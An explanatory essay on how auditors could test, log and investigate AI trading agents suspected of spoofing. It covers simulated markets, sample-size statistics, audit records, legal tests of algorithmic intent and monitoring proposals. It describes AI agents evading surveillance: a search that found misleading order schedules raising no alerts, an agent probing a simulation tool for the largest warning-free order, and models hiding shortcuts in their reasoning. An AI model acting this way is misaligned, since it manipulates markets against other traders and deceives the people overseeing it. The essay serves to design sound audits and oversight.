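A broker's checks can block or flag an agent's orders, but they can't show how the agent will behave in a new situation or why it placed a suspicious order. An auditor tries to find out both by testing the agent before it trades real money, making sure someone keeps full records while it trades, and investigating its purpose after an alert.

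### A test market that reacts

Firms usually test trading strategies on historical prices, which Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues call market replay in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019). A replayed market can't react to the agent, so a fake bid gains it nothing. An agent could trade through a year of old prices without placing a suspicious order and still spoof in a live market.

The alternative is a simulated market of trading programs that respond to the agent's orders. Its main weakness, as Balch and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody knows how realistic it is. Manipulation will look more profitable than it is if the simulated traders are too easy to fool, and unprofitable if they ignore the order book. An auditor should therefore test the agent against several mixes of traders.

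The auditor should give the agent legitimate tasks, since openly asking it to spoof mainly tests whether it recognises the word. The auditor can then vary the conditions that seem most likely to matter.

| Condition | Milder version | Harsher version |
|---|---|---|
| Profit pressure | "Grow this account" | "Make 5% a month" |
| Liquidity | A heavily traded share | A thinly traded token |
| Posting | Read-only news and prices | An account on a simulated social network |

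To test the last condition, an auditor could put a language-model agent in a market like the one Byrd built, where one trader reads posts and trades on them, and check whether the agent's posts favor its holdings.

The test also has to include every tool the customer's agent will have. The list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* covers placing, cancelling and simulating orders but not posting online, though an outside agent may have its own browser for that. The simulation tool returns warnings before a trade, so an agent could use it to find the largest order that raises no warning.

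Someone should read a sample of the sessions that raised no alerts, because an agent can profit from misleading orders without triggering surveillance rules. Nandi and colleagues had a program search for displayed orders that would gain from the price response without triggering their rules. It learned to place a 40-lot order just behind the best price, cancel it, place another order five ticks behind, and only then trade on the other side. The rules for large orders ignored anything more than three ticks away. In a simulator with a deliberately strong price response, this schedule kept about 81% of a cruder script's gain and raised no alerts in 100 test sessions.

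### How many sessions a test needs

If an agent misbehaves in a fraction p of its sessions, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent sessions is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). After 120 clean sessions, the true rate could still be about 2.5%.

The table applies the rule to the 70,000 agent accounts that Robinhood had in early July, assuming one session per account per day.

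| Clean sessions in the test | Highest rate still plausible | Bad sessions per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.5% | 1,750 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 70 |
| 210,000 | 0.0014% | 1 |

By late September, more than twice as many customers had an agent account, so the last column would also more than double.

The rule assumes that the sessions are independent, which they may not be. Each group of 120 Haiku sessions in Nandi and colleagues' study used only 30 different market paths, four times each. If the model always behaved the same way on a given path, the group would provide only as much evidence as 30 sessions, and a clean result would be consistent with a rate of almost 10%. When the researchers compared conditions, they accounted for this by treating each path as a single unit.

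Discarded sessions cause a similar problem. About 7% of the sessions in that study contained a reply that the software couldn't read, and the researchers left those sessions out of their paired comparisons. An auditor who wants to rule out a rate of 0.1% can't leave out 7% of the sessions, especially if unreadable replies are more common when the market is difficult.

Comparing two conditions also takes large samples. If adding profit pressure to the prompt raised the rate of misbehaviour from 1% to 3%, an auditor would need roughly 770 sessions with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

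Running 3,000 sessions in each of the eight combinations of conditions above would cost about $270 at the 1.1 cents per session that Nandi and colleagues paid. Longer sessions with reasoning switched on would cost more, but even at a hundred times the price the total would be about $27,000. A broker could pay that for each new version of a popular model, though an individual customer could not.

### What to record

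Once the agent trades real money, an investigator can only work with what someone saved.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the customer and the builder | Whether anyone asked for the tactic or demanded an unrealistic profit |
| Model version and settings | Which model to test again |
| Prices, news and notes the agent saw | Whether new information could explain a cancellation |
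| Written reasoning | What the agent gave as its purpose |
| Every attempted order, with the reason for any rejection | What the agent tried to do |
| Accepted orders, changes, cancellations and fills | What other traders saw and what the agent gained |
| Alerts and the responses to them | Who knew about the problem, and when |

Attempted orders matter as much as fills, because fills show only what the order gate and the other traders allowed. The sequence of attempts can show that an agent responded to a limit, for example by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones. Its reasoning might then show whether it was trying to get around the rule or just to finish a purchase.

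The record should contain the model's replies as well as its inputs, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Nandi and colleagues can replay every session exactly because they saved each reply. An agent's notes also change as it trades, so an investigator needs the version the agent read before placing the order in question. Neither the agent nor its builder should be able to edit the record afterwards.

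### Labels on orders

European rules help identify the program behind an order. Exchanges must be able to tell which orders an algorithm generated, and which algorithm it was, from flags that their members supply. Investment firms also report their trades to regulators with a code for the person or algorithm in the firm that made the investment decision.

These codes fit a bank's own trading program better than a customer's AI assistant. If the assistant decides to buy, the broker's report may show the customer as the buyer, because nobody at the broker made the decision. It is also unclear whether an agent needs a new code when its builder replaces the underlying model.

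In the US, the Consolidated Audit Trail follows each stock or option order from arrival to cancellation or execution, including any changes, and links it to a customer account. CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, requires its users to mark orders as manual or automated and to identify the person or team responsible. Neither the audit trail nor CME's labels identify the AI model that chose the order.

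A field for the model and its version would help regulators notice when many suspicious accounts run on the same model. But a broker can report the model only if the customer's software correctly identifies it.

Robinhood partly avoids the problem by confining each agent's trades to a dedicated account. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can still read the positions and order history of the customer's other Robinhood accounts. An investigator would need those records too, since an agent could trade against an order the customer placed by hand.

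### What Robinhood says it keeps

Robinhood says that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can review exactly what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. It is unclear how complete that review can be when another company provides the agent. The customer talks to Claude, ChatGPT or Grok on the AI company's platform, while Robinhood receives data requests and orders. The full record may therefore be split between the two companies, and Robinhood may never see the agent's reasoning.

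Robinhood has more control over the agent inside its own app. Its *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested that agent before release, provides for logging and retaining the user's prompts and the agent's output, memory and actions. It does not specifically mention rejected orders or reasoning that the agent does not display. Users can ask the agent to correct its memory file, which helps privacy but could remove evidence unless Robinhood keeps the earlier version.

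The same contract warns that the agent's orders may amount to spoofing or wash trading, and makes the user responsible "regardless of whether you intended it". The terms for ordinary customers may differ.

### What it means for an algorithm to intend something

Even a complete record doesn't settle why an agent placed an order, partly because people disagree about whether software can intend anything. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts definitions from criminal law so that a court could apply them to a program. Under its definition of direct intent, the program must have had a choice, been able to observe the result, foreseen by its own estimate that its action could cause the result, and aimed at that result. An investigator can infer the aim if the program passed up an action less likely to cause the result.

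That last inference is too broad for an order book. A genuine bid for 1,000 shares is more likely to raise the price than no bid, so by that reasoning an honest buyer would seem to have intended to raise the price.

Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that the program predicts with near certainty. His example is a person who blows up a plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die. The formal definition in his companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), can be applied without knowing the program's goal. That would help an investigator, but a market maker who knows that a large bid will move the price would again count as intending the move.

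Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a narrower definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants intending them to grow, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He does not intend to destroy it, because he would light the fire even if the car was going to be destroyed anyway.

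In spoofing, the outcome is a higher price and the alternative is not to bid. If the price were going to rise anyway, a spoofer would have no reason to place its fake bid, but a genuine buyer would still want the shares.

### Testing one cancelled order

Suppose an agent has 200 shares and $10,000. At 10:00 it offers the shares at $10.02 and bids for 1,000 more at $9.99. Someone buys the 200 shares half a minute later, and at 10:01 the agent cancels its bid.

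An investigator with good records can restore what the agent saw at 10:00 and run the same model many times. In one version, nothing changes. In another, the exchange hides the bid from other traders until it fills, so the bid can't move the price by being seen. In a third, a buyer is already waiting to pay $10.02 for the 200 shares. The results below are invented.

| Situation at 10:00 | Genuine buyer bids in | Spoofer bids in |
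|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 90 of 100 runs | 90 of 100 runs |
| Bid hidden from other traders | 87 of 100 runs | 15 of 100 runs |
| Buyer already waiting at $10.02 | 88 of 100 runs | 12 of 100 runs |

The small differences for the genuine buyer could easily be chance, but those for the spoofer could not.

This part of the test concerns the price, but the US spoofing ban depends on an intent to cancel. Ashton calls an intention about a later act ulterior intent. It requires a commitment, at the time the order is placed, to act in a certain way if a certain situation arises. The investigator can look for this commitment by restarting the test with the bid already in the book and varying what happens next. A genuine buyer should cancel after bad news about the company but usually keep the bid if its other order fills or the price falls towards $9.99. An agent that cancels in all these cases,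 and also when nothing happens, behaves much like Michael Coscia's programs.

The agent's beliefs can distort the test. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. It may instead have failed to recognise the instructions until the prompt named C-4. A trading agent that reads "your order cannot affect the price" might likewise suspect a test for manipulation and drop an innocent bid. Neutral wording, such as an ordinary exchange notice about hidden orders, would reduce this risk.

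A trader that learns needs a different version of the test. Byrd's spoofing learner chose its actions from a table of estimates fixed by its training. If an investigator made the other traders ignore the learner's bids, it would at first keep placing them, and the investigator would wrongly clear it. The investigator would have to retrain the learner in the changed market and see whether the bids disappeared.

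Some orders also have two purposes. An agent might want both the 1,000 shares and a higher price, and if either reason is enough, it would still bid even if the bid were hidden. Ward and colleagues' full definition deals with this by fixing several outcomes at once, although they concede that checking every combination is impractical. The simpler test may be enough for some legal purposes, since the judge in Neil Phillips's trial told jurors that trades Phillips would have made anyway were not manipulative.

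A clear result would still be evidence only about the agent. Ashton notes that a program's intention does not establish that its owner had the same intention, though it may help a court judge what the owner knew.

### The agent's own explanation

A language-model agent may have written down why it placed the bid. If it wrote at 10:00 "display a large bid to draw in buyers, then withdraw it", the investigator hardly needs the experiment. An explanation that the agent gives after an alert is weaker evidence, because the model may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the order.

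The absence of a written plan to spoof is weaker evidence than the presence of one. Suppose 60% of spoofing agents would write down their plan, and one honest agent in 1,000 would write something that looks like such a plan. Finding a plan would then multiply the odds of spoofing by 600, while finding none would reduce them by only 60%. An investigator can therefore rely heavily on a note that describes a plan to spoof, but shouldn't clear an agent because its notes don't contain one.

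Developers can unintentionally make an agent's reasoning records less reliable. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide a shortcut instead of avoiding it. A broker that wants reliable records should therefore not use them to train the agent to sound compliant.

An agent's reasoning can also be wrong without being deceptive, as when an agent in Luo and colleagues' study broke a price limit it had just stated. Such reasoning is evidence of confusion, which matters because an accident needs a different remedy from a deliberate plan.

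### Supervision by other programs

People can't read the reasoning behind every order from 150,000 accounts, so some researchers want software to do most of the supervising. Kurshan and colleagues propose a four-layer system in which a monitor beside each model can stop that model within milliseconds. Each firm combines the reports from its monitors, and regulators run programs that compare firms. Each intervention goes into a permanent log, and the firm's records link each control decision to the version of the policy in force at the time.

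In one spoofing example, Byrd's detector would run alongside the trading agent. The firm would run a broader version to look for spoofing split among several agents, and the regulator would run another to look for patterns across firms, which would help detect agents that split their orders between brokers.

However, the proposal is a design that has not been built or measured. The abstract says the example shows how the controls quarantine harmful behaviour in real time, but the example only assigns earlier research results to the four layers. Regulators would also receive anonymous, aggregated data to protect confidentiality, but to connect a bid at one broker with a sale at another, they would need to know that both came from the same customer.

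Adding detectors doesn't always improve detection. When Nandi and colleagues combined their three detectors, they caught no more manipulation than with the trained detector alone, and false alarms for the large market maker rose from 15 to 23 in 100 sessions.

How agents would adapt to constant monitoring is also uncertain. Kurshan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program that tried to avoid a spoofing detector eventually became an honest market maker. The search by Nandi and colleagues instead produced orders that avoided the rules and still misled the market. The outcome probably depends on whether the detector misses a profitable form of manipulation.

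Another proposal, *Unsupervised Detection of Speculative Regimes and the Empirical Audit of Agentic Responsibility*, monitors whole markets instead of individual agents. It sorts price movements into "responsible" and "speculative" periods. By this measure, Bitcoin was four times as likely to enter a speculative period as a fund that tracks large US companies. The method might detect that many agents are trading alike, but it can't identify which agent placed a fake order or why.

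### Who should audit

The company that made the model knows it best and can retrain it, but has a commercial reason to let it pass an audit. The broker holds the order records but may earn money from the trades. The customer has neither the data nor the skill to audit the agent.

Even careful researchers have difficulty testing their own work. Nandi and colleagues wrote the manipulative scripts, the honest scripts and the surveillance rules themselves, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the project reviewed which scripts counted as honest. A broker that designed its own test could easily leave out the tactic its agent would use.

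The best arrangement is probably for an independent auditor to design the test markets and keep some of them secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass. Brokers would pay for the tests and supply the trading records, and a regulator would choose or approve the auditor so that brokers couldn't pick a lenient one. Since many customers use the same few models, the auditor could test each popular combination of model, tools and standard instructions once per version. Unusual combinations would go untested, so a broker could give agents that use them smaller limits or require the customer to approve each order.
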